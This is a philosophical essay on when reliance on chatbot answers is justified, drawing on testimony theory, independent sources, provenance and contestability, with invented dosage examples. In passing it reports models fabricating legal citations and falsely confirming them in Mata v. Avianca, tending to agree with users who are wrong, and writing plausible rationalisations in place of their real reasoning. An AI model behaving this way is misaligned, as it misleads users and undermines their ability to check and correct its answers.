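# Checking AI answers: independent sources, provenance and contestability as conditions for justified reliance

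## What does it mean to rely on an AI answer, and how can one be checked?

Relying on an AI answer means using it as a basis for belief or action. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a blood test relies on the reply if they believe it or use it to decide whether to call their doctor. Reliance is warranted when there are adequate grounds for it, even if the answer turns out to be false. Researchers disagree about what those grounds must include. One view is that the person must have some way to check the answer.

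KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by a US health policy organisation, found that 32% of American adults had turned to AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (2026) reports that 22% get health information from chatbots at least sometimes, compared with 85% from health care providers. The polls asked different questions, which probably explains some of the gap between the two chatbot figures. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports that nearly all users find the information helpful, yet most of the users Pew Research Center surveyed did not rate it highly accurate. They were more likely to call it convenient. A fair number of people seem to rely on chatbots' answers without much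 confidence in them.

### A patient and her doctor

A doctor tells a patient that her irregular heartbeat is premature ventricular contraction. She believes him, though she hasn't read the heart trace and wouldn't know how to. This is epistemic dependence, which means believing something based on evidence that someone or something else has but the believer doesn't.

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without possessing the evidence, including his irregular heartbeat, the danger of cigarettes and the state of his carburetor. He then asked whether such beliefs can be rational. In his analysis, a doctor has good reasons to believe a diagnosis, and the patient has good reasons to believe that the doctor has them. The patient's reasons, such as the doctor's training and the fact that the doctor carried out an examination, bear on whether the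 doctor knows the subject, but they do not strengthen the case for the diagnosis itself. A chain of such appeals therefore has to end with someone who has the evidence.

Hardwig thinks a layperson can rationally believe an expert's claim even if she could not do the inquiry behind it, judge that inquiry or follow the expert's explanation of it. Otherwise, he argues, we would have to call a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture irrational, and hold that individuals become less rational as their culture learns more. He also thinks a patient should not read up a bit and then diagnose herself, because the belief she would reach that way is likely to be cruder and less reliable than her doctor's.

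She can check, up to a point, by asking other physicians which local cardiologists are good. But this adds a third person to the formula, C, whose word B takes about A, and Hardwig remarks that she has only extended and refined her reliance on experts. That seems right, since checking usually shifts dependence to a better source rather than removing it.

### When a chatbot does the telling

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for learning something by being told it. The survey article *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* opens with an example in which someone tells you that your team won last night. If the speaker is a friend you know to be a reliable sports reporter, your belief is clearly justified. If the speaker is a stranger, it is less clear whether your belief is justified. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists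 hold that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe what people say unless there is reason for doubt. Thomas Reid, the early source of the non-reductionist view, based it partly on human nature, arguing that people are disposed to tell the truth and that hearers have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. It is hard to see how this presumptive right would extend to believing a chatbot.

Whether AI output counts as testimony is disputed. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that it doesn't. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that asserting something commits the speaker to defending the claim with reasons and to taking the blame if it was careless. Because nobody can hold a machine responsible in that way, they conclude that its output gives no reason for belief until one or more people accept responsibility for it. Elizabeth Fricker (2023), in *Real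 and Fake Testimony*, calls such output fake testimony. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) similarly argues that language models, the systems behind chatbots, inherit traces of people telling each other things from their training text, but lack the standing of a person who tells someone something.

By contrast, *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people already treat AI outputs as claims that can be true or false, challenged and retracted, so they cannot coherently exempt whichever subjects they like. The paper's own concern is what AI systems report about their inner states. Vocabulary may be part of the trouble. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, points out that most of the concepts in this branch of philosophy assume human speakers.

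For someone deciding whether to believe an AI answer, the checks that apply to human speakers, and may be missing here, matter more than what the answer is called. Rowe's note *Epistemic accountability* (2026) lists three: a student can ask a teacher to justify a claim, a reader can trace a textbook's claims to their evidence, and people who are persistently wrong suffer professionally. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) adds the institutions behind human experts, such as peer review and penalties for dishonesty. Even a patient who never checks her doctor relies on people who do. Rowe's note probably overstates the contrast when it denies that chatbots have any track record or traceable sources, since users form a view of what a system is good at, and some systems point to documents.

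How far an AI answer can be traced to its sources depends on how it was produced. A language model learns from a very large body of text by adjusting numerical settings called parameters, which hold whatever it retains about the world. When it answers from its parameters alone, it generates a likely sequence of words without consulting any document that a reader could later check.

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first fetches documents, from the web or a chosen collection, and then writes an answer from them. This is the only case in which the user can open a source that contributed to the answer.

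A reference in an AI answer doesn't prove that the model retrieved a source, because a model can generate text in the form of a reference without looking anything up. In a BMJ Open study of five chatbots, covered in Telegraph India's *Do you use AI for medical advice, health research?*, no chatbot gave a fully accurate reference list. The researchers described answering from training data as the default, but not every product works this way. Marchal and colleagues describe research agents that compare several sources during a single task.

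### True, accepted, warranted

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) distinguishes three things that people often confuse: whether an answer is true, whether the user accepts it, and whether the user has grounds to accept it. Accuracy tests evaluate a system's output, and studies of user behaviour measure whether people accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. Neither shows whether a particular person had adequate grounds for relying on a particular answer.

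The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* accepted a false answer from ChatGPT and filed a brief citing court cases it had made up, with plausible names and quotations. When others questioned whether the cases existed, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT, which replied that they did. The court sanctioned both lawyers and their firm.

A user can also accept a true answer without good grounds. Karnatak and colleagues imagine one user who accepts a correct output after examining the evidence, and another who accepts it because the interface encourages deference regardless of the output's quality. In a study that counts correct acceptances, the two users score the same. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, reviews experiments in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was right.

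A person can have adequate grounds for a false belief. An everyday example is a patient who is wrong about her heart because she followed the advice of a careful doctor who was mistaken. Hardwig's notion of an expert requires sustained and relevant inquiry, but it does not require the expert's views to be true.

A harder case resembles the patient's. A user looks carefully at a chatbot's signs of reliability, such as confident phrasing, but those signs are by-products of how the system generates text. Karnatak and colleagues call this misinformed deference and count it as unwarranted. The user may have been as conscientious as the patient, so warrant can't depend only on how hard the user tried. A doctor's training has something to do with getting diagnoses right, whereas confident phrasing may have very little to do with getting facts right.

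Warrant also comes in degrees. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, grade a language model's recommendation by how far its support reaches. A recommendation may lack support even in the case described, hold there but fail under some reasonable narrowing of the case, survive every such narrowing but fail in some broader or related case, or survive all of these. Warrant can't be observed directly, so they estimate it by giving the model the same choice repeatedly, reordering the options, then narrowing and widening the context, and noting where its preference changes. Across 100 test prompts, higher grades went with more agreement among independent human judges for all seven models, significantly so for six. This method looks useful for questions that have no right answer to look up. But every test relies on the model's own answers, so a mistake the model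 makes consistently would get the highest grade.

### Three checks on one painkiller

A way to test an answer that does not pass through the system that gave it is a re-check route. The strong claim about AI answers, and the one under test, is that reliance on them stays warranted only while the user can do at least one of the following:

- consult an independent source, meaning one whose errors do not have the same causes as the errors of the answer;
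- trace the answer's provenance, the record of where a claim came from and what happened to it on the way;
- contest the answer, which takes a practical ability to challenge it and have it reconsidered and, if wrong, corrected.

Karnatak and colleagues defend a stricter version of this claim. They require "epistemic access", which has three necessary parts: a verifiable link between claim and evidence, enough information to see why the system picked its sources, and contestability. The system must also signal its limits and must not discount what particular groups of users know. Whether even the weaker claim is true is a separate question, and Hardwig's patient, who can judge so little of the evidence for herself, is an obvious difficulty for it.

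An example makes the three checks easier to compare. The drug, web page, leaflet and figures are all invented. A man with toothache asks a chatbot how many tablets of a common painkiller an adult may take in a day. The chatbot answers eight and links to a page on a health website. His tablets are 200 mg each, so eight come to 1,600 mg.

He unfolds the official leaflet from the box and reads that the limit is six tablets, or 1,200 mg. The leaflet is a nearly independent source, because the manufacturer is unlikely to have made the same mistake as the chatbot. If the chatbot had learned its figure from a copy of this leaflet, he might not notice a misprint. He now knows the limit, which is what he most needs to know, and he would have known it even if the chatbot had cited nothing. He does not know why the chatbot's figure was wrong, or whether to worry about the other things it has told him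 this week.

So he follows the link. The page does give a limit of eight tablets, but its table is for a 150 mg version of the drug, so eight tablets also come to 1,200 mg. A note under the table cites the leaflet for that weaker product as the source. The figure was correct for that product, but the chatbot applied it to a different tablet. He could not have learned this from the leaflet in his own box. The page also gives a lower limit for people with liver disease, which the chatbot left out. This check took him longer, and it worked only because he noticed a tablet strength in a table heading.

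A figure can be traced to its source and still be wrong, because the source itself may be wrong. A link may also lead to a real page that doesn't support the answer, as happens with some legal research tools.

His last option is to dispute the figure. Before mentioning the leaflet, he bluffs that he thought the limit was ten. If the chatbot agrees, its later agreement with six is no evidence that six is right. According to Rowe's note, language models tend to agree with users who are wrong. If instead the chatbot rejects ten, changes its answer to six when he quotes the leaflet, and adds that its original figure assumed 150 mg tablets, he has learned something about how the answer responds to reasons, which he could not have learned from any document.

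On Lumbroso's scale, a reason is legible if a third party can read it, contestable if it specifies what would overturn it, and verifiable if someone can check it against what the system does. The answer "eight tablets" gives no reason, while "eight, assuming 150 mg tablets" includes an assumption the user can check on the box.

Disputing the answer is also the only one of the three checks that could get the error fixed. Even if he reads the leaflet and follows the link, the next person with toothache will still be told eight. Typing an objection into the chat may not change that, because the objection goes back to the system that made the mistake. One of the lawyers in *Mata* tried this and got only reassurance. For an answer to be fully contestable, the objection has to reach someone who can correct it, perhaps a pharmacist who reads error reports at the company.

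In a version of the case without these checks, the tablets come loose in a bag with no leaflet, and the chatbot answers from memory, gives no link and agrees with any number he proposes. He has no other source to turn to and nobody to complain to. The claim implies that his reliance on the answer is then unwarranted, even if the number is correct.

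## Does reliance stop being justified when an answer cannot be checked?

The man with the loose tablets can't test the chatbot's answer, and he has no particular reason to think that this chatbot gets doses right. Most people would probably tell him not to swallow eight tablets, but we can't tell from this case which of the two problems makes his reliance unwarranted. Suppose he learns that pharmacists asked this chatbot a thousand dosage questions and found two wrong answers (the numbers here are invented). He still can't check his own answer, yet relying on it now looks far more reasonable. Anyone who thinks that warranted reliance requires a check has to explain what is still missing.

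### Why an informant has to be recognisable

The best argument for requiring a check begins with what people want from an informant. Edward Craig, in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), described the good informant as someone whom a person who needs an answer can identify as likely to be right. Karnatak and colleagues build on his account, arguing that competence isn't enough because the inquirer also needs some detectable sign by which to judge whether to rely on the informant. For example, if one woman in a village always knows which mushrooms are safe, her knowledge doesn't help a hungry stranger who can't tell her from her neighbours.

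The same problem arises with two chatbots that write equally fluent prose, if one gets 99 of 100 dosage questions right and the other 70 (invented figures again). A user who happens to open the better one will probably get a true answer. But she would have believed the worse one just as readily, so it seems wrong to say she had good grounds for her belief. If she can check the answers, she has a way to find out which chatbot she is using.

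A user also has to understand what a refusal to answer means. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, a question-answering system for development policy with over 2,200 professional users, which declines to answer when its documents don't support a claim. When its collection held about 50 reports, it declined 40% to 70% of the time, and users took the refusals to mean that the system wasn't very capable. After the collection grew to over 4,000 World Bank reports, the rate fell below 10%, and users could read a refusal as a judgment about the evidence. The collection and the refusal rate changed together, so their effects can't be separated, but the case suggests that users can misread a refusal even when it accurately reflects a lack of evidence.

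Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, rejects the non-reductionist view that hearers have a presumptive right to believe what people say. She argues that anyone competent in a language knows too much about how assertions can differ from the truth to want to form beliefs that way. Hearers should instead monitor speakers for signs of insincerity or incompetence. The survey *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls the underlying worry the Vulnerability Problem: taking someone's word means granting authority to a speaker who could lie, be wrong or mislead.

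Fricker's account of what a hearer has to know about a speaker is precise enough to apply to a chatbot. As a first approximation, a speaker S is trustworthy about a claim P on an occasion if, were S to assert P, P would be true. She rejects a weaker formula, "either S doesn't assert P or P is true", because anyone who already knows P also knows that this formula holds, even if they know nothing about S, and trustworthiness has to be a fact about S. So when a user finds the dose a chatbot gave her printed in a leaflet, she knows the dose on the leaflet's authority, and she learns little about the chatbot from one match. She learns more from many matches. Fricker allows that repeatedly finding a speaker to be right gives the hearer inductive grounds for a more general trust.

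Monitoring may not achieve much on its own. Psychologists who study deception have found that people are poor at telling honest speakers from dishonest ones, and a chatbot gives them even less to go on, since it can produce a false sentence in the same tone as a true one. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use "epistemia" for situations where plausible wording replaces evaluation, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. A search engine returns documents for readers to weigh, whereas a chatbot returns one fluent answer that may omit disagreement among the underlying sources. If users can't identify good answers by how they sound, they seem to need something outside the answer to test it against.

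Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and argue that a language model generates true and false sentences by the same process, and is right only when its probabilities happen to match the facts or when some outside mechanism constrains it. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how often the probabilities match the facts. If they did so 999 times in 1,000, a user who knew this would have little reason to distrust the model's answers.

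### Three conditions that cannot stand in for one another

Karnatak and colleagues turn these ideas into requirements on AI systems used for serious work such as medicine and law. They start from two things philosophers ask of a trustworthy speaker, competence and attention to the audience's situation. From competence they derive "epistemic humility", which requires the system to show the limits of its reliability while the user is deciding whether to rely on it, and to keep doing so when the user asks for confirmation. From attention to the audience they derive epistemic access and "resistance to epistemic injustice", a rule against discounting what particular groups know or need.

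They call the three conditions non-fungible, meaning that a system can't make up for falling short on one by doing very well on another. To show this, they remove one condition at a time. A system may admit its uncertainty and take its users seriously but give them answers they can't inspect. Another may let users inspect everything but still sound more confident than its evidence permits. Even a candid and inspectable system may treat some people as less worth informing. In IatroBench, a test of medical answers that they discuss, researchers presented the same clinical facts as either a patient's question or a doctor's, and the five models compared gave the doctor fuller guidance. Stating confidence more accurately would not have helped the patient get that guidance.

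The reasoning draws on the capabilities approach, a theory of welfare associated with Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. In this theory, a good life has several components, and more of one doesn't make up for a serious lack of another. An average "trustworthiness score" can therefore hide a failure, so Karnatak and colleagues want evaluators to report on each condition separately.

This argument shows that a system can be defective in three different ways, but it doesn't quite show that any one defect leaves the user without adequate grounds for relying on it. A patient may have excellent grounds to believe her doctor's diagnosis even if he is brusque, overconfident and bad at explaining himself. Karnatak and colleagues partly address this problem by treating each condition as a threshold that varies with the risks and the users, but they leave open where any particular threshold lies.

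Marchal and colleagues propose that an AI agent should make falsifiable claims, stated so that someone could prove them wrong. On request, it should supply an audit trail covering its evidence, the tools it used, how it vetted its sources, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. They compare this to the methods section of a scientific paper. A falsifiable answer about whether a tenant may withhold rent, for instance, might name the statute and add that the answer changes if the lease is commercial.

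The audit trail has to describe the reasoning that produced the answer, but Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that current models can instead write a plausible explanation for a conclusion they had reached anyway. They also note that people may ignore complex explanations, or may rely on the system more just because it offers an explanation. A false audit trail could easily be worse than none, since users would mistake it for a check.

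### Believing without the evidence

A patient who believes her doctor is an obvious problem for the view that justified reliance requires checking, and Hardwig gives a more striking example, a particle physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years making and improving the equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting the data. Five groups in different places then analysed the pictures, measuring 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the 99 would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article. Nobody could have repeated the work alone, and trying would have been pointless because other teams would have overtaken the result long before one person could finish. If a belief is warranted only when the believer can check it, nobody has ever had a warranted belief in that result, including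 the people who produced it.

Hardwig suggests that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the community knows it although no single member does. Kappel's *Believing on Trust* (2014) proposes how the same kind of trust can ground justified belief and knowledge.

But this reliance is justified partly by other people's checking. Hardwig remarks that scientists don't repeat each other's experiments unless the experiment is important and something about it seems fishy, which implies that they sometimes do. He also thinks that bias and bad faith matter less among peers than between an expert and a layperson, because peers will detect them. A layperson usually can't, so she may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is lying, is covering for colleagues or has a stake in the outcome. The physicists in his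 example trust results they haven't checked, but somebody in their community has a fair chance of catching an error.

The philosopher Tyler Burge defends a more general permission to believe. Under his Acceptance Principle, as set out in Graham (2018), *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, a person is entitled to accept a proposition that someone presents as true and that she finds intelligible, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge thinks the principle needs no support from experience because, roughly, an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and a rational source is, other things being equal, a guide to the truth. On this view, the hearer doesn't need a check, or even evidence about the speaker, as long as she has no good reason for doubt.

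This may not help a chatbot's user much. The step from intelligible words to a rational source was plausible when only people produced such words. A language model learned from text that rational people wrote, so its output may inherit some of their reliability, but it can also recombine their words into a claim that none of them made. Even if the principle extends to chatbots, stronger reasons for doubt override it, and a user who knows that chatbots invent references already has one. Graham also raises three doubts about Burge's justification of the principle.

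Reliabilists, following Alvin Goldman's 1979 account, hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can defend it. Marchal and colleagues point out that, on this view, an AI system doesn't need understanding or intentions for its outputs to be justified, provided it reliably tracks the truth. Reliance on a dependable system would then be justified even without checking its answers.

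Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts part of this. Language models can reliably pass on information whose basis people have already established, which gives users reliabilist justification. It doesn't give them reflective justification, which requires a person to grasp why a claim is true or, failing that, to keep assessing how reliable the source is. Hila's main worry is that as more people settle for reliable outputs they don't understand, they become less able to do their part as professionals and citizens. This is a good reason to keep some people in the habit of checking, but less clearly a reason to call any one person's reliance unwarranted.

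A more direct problem for reliabilism comes from the two chatbots with equally fluent prose. Suppose the user picks between them by tossing a coin and gets the better one. The process of asking this chatbot is right 99 times in 100, but the process of tossing a coin and asking whichever chatbot it selects is right 84.5 times in 100, the average for the two chatbots. Philosophers call this the generality problem: any belief belongs to many processes, each with its own success rate, and reliabilism by itself doesn't determine which process counts. Language models make the problem worse because their abilities are uneven. A model that does well on adult doses may do badly on children's, so "asking a chatbot about medicine" has no single reliability.

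In Ferrario's version of reliabilism, which Karnatak and colleagues summarise, a user's confidence in a system is justified when she formed it through a reliable way of assessing systems. This resolves the coin-toss case and brings reliabilism fairly close to Fricker's view, since the user now needs a sound basis for thinking the source trustworthy.

### Does every check rest on more testimony?

A critic can also object that if accepting testimony requires a check, and every check is more testimony, then no reliance is ever justified. A user who checks a dose in a leaflet relies on the leaflet. If she then asks a pharmacist about the leaflet, she relies on the pharmacist, who learned from teachers and books. Hardwig's patient was in the same position when she asked other physicians about cardiologists.

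Fricker replies by asking only for a "local" reduction, which shows that this speaker is trustworthy about this matter on this occasion. A "global" reduction would show that testimony in general is reliable without using anything learned from testimony. She agrees that this looks hopeless, because children acquire their language and their picture of the world by simply trusting adults. But a hearer can attempt a local reduction without first vindicating everything she has ever learned from others. The user with the leaflet wants to know whether to take eight tablets, not whether testimony in general is reliable.

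Another reply draws on Hardwig's point that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. For a leaflet, the chain plausibly ends with the people who ran the drug trials. When a model answers from its parameters, the user can't tell whether such a chain exists. The answer may report what a trial established, or it may be a plausible number the model generated. Tracing the answer can help the user find out which, even though she has to take someone's word at every link.

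A check can be worth making even if it relies on more testimony. Asking a chatbot the same question twice gives someone little more reason to believe the answer, but asking a pharmacist adds a source whose mistakes probably have different causes. Even so, seemingly separate sources share errors more often than people might expect. The regress objection shows that checking doesn't free people from dependence on others, but it doesn't refute the more modest claim that checking makes them less likely to end up believing something false.

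Hardwig argues that a layperson who contests an expert's answer may raise a good objection, even a devastating one, but that only someone with the expert's training can judge whether it succeeds. She may have to accept that it fails even though it still seems good to her. A chatbot's user is in the same position, and may also not know whether anyone or anything competent is judging her objection.

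### Someone to hold accountable

Inkeri Koskinen argues in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2024) that existing accounts of scientific knowledge can't explain how researchers' dependence on AI tools is justified. Philosophers of science largely accept that researchers who can't check each other's work need to trust each other, and that trust is more than reliance. A chemist relies on a thermometer, but she trusts a colleague, whom others can hold accountable for careless work. Researchers now depend on AI tools that are opaque even to experts, much as they depend on colleagues. Koskinen argues that these tools aren't suitable objects of trust because they aren't agents and nobody can hold them accountable.

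The main question is whether depending on a system we cannot inspect requires trust or only reliance with good grounds. Most people use thermometers successfully without understanding them, because manufacturers calibrate them and take responsibility for faulty batches. A hospital could likewise test a diagnostic system and take responsibility for its mistakes. A defender of Koskinen could answer that calibration covers nearly everything a thermometer does, whereas nobody can test a general-purpose chatbot on all the questions people will ask it. This seems right, and it makes an accountable person most valuable for the answers that nobody tested.

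Even so, a company can be accountable for an answer without giving people more reason to believe it. If a company promises to compensate anyone who takes a wrong dose on its chatbot's advice, the promise gives customers more reason to believe that a given dose is right only to the extent that it makes the company more careful.

### Deferring, with exceptions

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks how a reasonable user should treat a system that really is more reliable than she is. One answer, "AI preemptionism", is that the system's verdict should replace her own reasons entirely. The argument is that mixing a worse judgment into a better one tends to lower accuracy. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system answers 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If the user overrules it on a hunch 8 times and is right in 3 of those cases, she gains 3 correct answers but loses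 5, and finishes with 93.

Lange rejects preemptionism, partly because users will tend to assume that an impressive system has already considered whatever they know. A doctor who adopts an unexplained verdict and drops her own reasoning also ends up with a belief that has no basis she can examine. On the "total evidence" account that Lange prefers, the system's output is a weighty reason that joins the user's other reasons. She defers by default, but holds back or reconsiders if any of these conditions is met:

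- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- she has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

Suppose the user in the example overrules the system only when she has evidence of that last kind. She overrules it 3 times and is right twice, so she finishes with 96 correct answers, one more than the system alone.

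When none of the four conditions is met, Lange's user defers, and the user's own reasons make no difference to what she believes. In ordinary use, then, the account is closer to preemptionism than its name suggests. It doesn't require a check on every answer, but the user needs some chance of noticing when one of the conditions is met. She can't notice a disagreement without a second source, and she won't hear about recurring errors unless somebody looks for them and publishes the results. Lange thinks that few current systems will easily qualify for this kind of deference, and that narrow medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation come close.

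### One way of checking, or all of them?

The claim under test requires only one of its three checks. Karnatak and colleagues require all three parts of epistemic access, though they don't require an independent source. A user who has all three parts also satisfies the weaker claim, so the two standards differ only when she has one way of checking but lacks another.

In a hypothetical case, a nurse asks her hospital's AI assistant for the maximum infusion rate of a drug. The assistant gives a number but cites no source and offers no way to report a mistake. The nurse also has a printed drug guide on the shelf behind her, which the hospital's pharmacists compiled before the assistant existed. Her reliance on the assistant is justified under the "or" standard, because she can consult an independent source in half a minute, but not under the "and" standard, because the assistant gives her nothing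 to inspect and no way to object.

If she opens the guide and finds the same number, the "and" standard seems to misjudge her, because she then has as good a reason to set that rate as anyone on the ward. Karnatak and colleagues could fairly reply that they are judging what the assistant provides, and that her grounds now come from the guide. The "and" standard makes good sense as a specification for building or buying a system, but as an account of when a person has adequate grounds, it leaves out what that person knows from other sources.

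They also sensibly relax their own requirement that all the conditions be met. When a company can't disclose how its system reached an answer, they would still accept the system for high-stakes use if the company provided either alternative audit mechanisms, ways to contest the answer, or summaries of the evidence.

The "or" standard has the opposite fault. Suppose the nurse never opens the guide. A colleague on the next ward gets the same number from the same assistant, but somebody has borrowed that ward's copy. By the "or" standard, the nurse's reliance is warranted and her colleague's isn't, although they have the same evidence and neither has looked anything up. It is hard to see what an unopened book adds to anyone's grounds. Access to the guide would help if the nurse opened it whenever a number looked odd, because she would then catch some of the wrong ones. But in that case her habits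 matter as much as her access, and many people who can check an answer don't do it.

### What "can check" has to mean

In principle, someone can check almost anything. Hardwig says he can readily imagine how he would get the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but can't imagine doing it for all of them. If "can check" means "can check in principle", the claim rules out almost nothing. Even the man with the loose tablets could send them to a laboratory and read up on the drug.

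A stronger reading is that the user herself can check the answer with the time, skill, money and access she can reasonably bring to it. Karnatak and colleagues have something like this in mind when they point out that a lawyer with a real citation may still have to work out whether the passage is part of the court's ruling, whether it is still good law and whether it bears on her case. She can verify the answer in principle, but the work involved may defeat the purpose of asking.

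This reading sets a real condition on reliance, but it rules out too much. Hardwig quotes Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch on a layperson who somehow gets the use of an observatory. He would not know how to handle the instruments, and if his observation contradicted the astronomers, he could rightly assume that the mistake was his. A check that someone can't carry out competently gives her little reason to believe its result, however little effort it takes. If users had to be able to check for themselves, patients would not be justified in relying on doctors, and AI answers would be least usable for people who know little about the subject, who often have the most reason to ask.

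That leaves checking by someone else on the user's behalf, such as a pharmacist who tests a sample of the assistant's answers every month. This reading fits both the patients and the physicists. But other people have to actually do the checking, since being able to check doesn't catch any errors. The user also needs some reason to believe that they do it and that the results are good, because otherwise she still can't tell the two chatbots apart.

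### Grounds for reliance, or evidence of reliability?

Being able to check an answer might be part of what justifies relying on it, so that relying on an answer the user can't check is wrong for that reason alone. Alternatively, checkability might be evidence that the system is reliable. In that case, the user's evidence of reliability justifies her reliance, and checking is one way to get that evidence.

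The objections count heavily against the idea that being able to check an answer is itself what justifies relying on it. That idea implies that patients and particle physicists are not justified in believing most of what they believe, and it is hard to explain how a drug guide nobody opens could justify relying on an answer. The pharmacists' thousand questions also count against the idea, because they gave the man with the loose tablets a good reason to rely on an answer without giving him any way to test it.

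Checkability works much better as evidence. Past checks produce the track record that Fricker describes. If pharmacists sampled 200 of the assistant's answers about adult infusion rates and found 196 correct (invented figures), the nurse has a fair reason to rely on the next such answer, even without a citation. She has much less reason to rely on an answer about a newborn. Openness to checking can also be evidence before anyone checks. A person who tells you where to check his claim risks being caught if he is lying, so the offer is a modest sign of honesty. A reference from a language model is a weaker sign, because the model can attach one to a false answer as easily as to a true one and has no reputation of its own to protect.

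A user may rely on an answer she can't check, provided that others have checked enough answers of that kind, that those answers held up, and that she has good reason to believe both things. Language models need this record of checked answers more than pocket calculators do. Engineers understand how a calculator's circuits add, so people have grounds for trusting it without checking its sums. Nobody can yet show from a language model's design that it will get drug doses right, so nearly all the grounds for relying on one come, directly or indirectly, from people having checked its answers to similar questions. When the stakes are high or the question is unusual, that record may not be enough, and the user will need a check on the answer itself.

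The hardest cases are answers that nobody can check. Marchal and colleagues consider AI agents whose understanding exceeds human knowledge in some field, and suggest judging the quality of their process by whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and internally consistent. Of these, only testability lets people check the answer, by looking for what would follow if it were true. A wrong answer can still be plausible and consistent. If an answer has no consequences that anyone can test, a user can only extrapolate from the system's record on questions that people were able to settle, and that record supports reliance less the more the new question differs from those.

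## When does a second source count as an independent check?

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer will often look for a second source and feel reassured if it agrees. How much the agreement should reassure her depends on what she would have found there if the chatbot had been wrong. If she would have found the same mistake, the agreement gives her no reason to be more confident.

### What agreement is worth

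Suppose a chatbot gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and a user looks up every question in a second source (all the figures in this example are invented). The second source matches 810 of the 900 right answers, or 90%. It also repeats some proportion, s, of the 100 wrong ones. When the two agree, the probability that the chatbot is right is therefore:

0.81 / (0.81 + 0.1s)

| s | Wrong answers repeated | Probability the chatbot is right if they agree | Probability the chatbot is right if they disagree |
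|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.479 |
| 0.6 | 60 of 100 | 0.931 | 0.692 |
| 0.9 | 90 of 100 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

When s is 0.9, the user learns nothing, because the second source matches wrong answers as often as right ones. It still gets at least 81% of the questions right, so accuracy alone doesn't make a source useful for confirming an answer.

The odds that the chatbot is right start at 9 to 1, and agreement from the second source multiplies them by 0.9/s. If s is 0.02, they rise to 405 to 1, but if s is 0.6, they rise only to 13.5 to 1.

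Independence comes in degrees, which s measures. An independent source will usually have a low s. Users rarely know s, so they have to estimate it from how the second source got its answer.

### Followers and copiers

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a layperson choosing between two experts who disagree. She might count how many other experts take each side. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own word, even though each is exactly as accurate as he is. Likewise, hearing a rumour from four neighbours is no better than hearing it from one if they all accepted it uncritically from the same person.

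His proof compares the probability that Y believes a claim when X believes it and it is true with the probability that Y believes it when X believes it and it is false. In the chatbot example these are 0.9 and s. If they are equal, they cancel out, and Y's agreement makes the claim no more probable than X's belief already did. Goldman calls such a Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. Y doesn't have to copy X every time. A follower who adopts 40% of the guru's true beliefs and 40% of the false ones is as useless for confirming them as one who adopts them all.

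Goldman describes two ways in which agreement from a second source, Y, can add support to a claim made by a first source, X. Y may reach the same belief without relying on X, as when two eyewitnesses separately see the same event. Or Y may start from X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and find that they fail. A checker who has read the original answer can therefore still be useful, if she would have rejected a bad answer.

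The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a layperson who knows nothing about how two experts are connected may assume their opinions are independent. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third party, even if they have never influenced each other. His reply applies well to language models, since their developers train them on much of the same public text.

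Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that dependent opinions tend to add support. Barnett explains her argument in *Belief Dependence* with the example of a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at the papers of three classmates, all about equally good at logic. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have another, but Chad copied his from Beth, so it seems that his answer shouldn't count. Lackey replies that this depends on how he copied. If he double-checked Beth's answer, or at least considered whether she was reliable, his copying is some evidence in her favour. If he copied blindly, it adds nothing, but Lackey thinks his irrationality explains this without a general rule against dependent opinions.

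Much of this disagreement goes away once we ask whether Chad copies right answers more often than wrong ones. A careful Chad does, because he would sometimes have declined to copy a wrong answer, so his agreement counts for something. A blind Chad copies both equally often. Lackey's careful copier isn't a counterexample to Goldman's calculation, but he shows that "Chad got it from Beth" is too little information to dismiss Chad's answer. *When experts disagree* (2006) objects more directly that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument makes an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic is hard to dispute when right and wrong answers are equally likely to be copied, but people can reasonably disagree about how often real followers copy that blindly.

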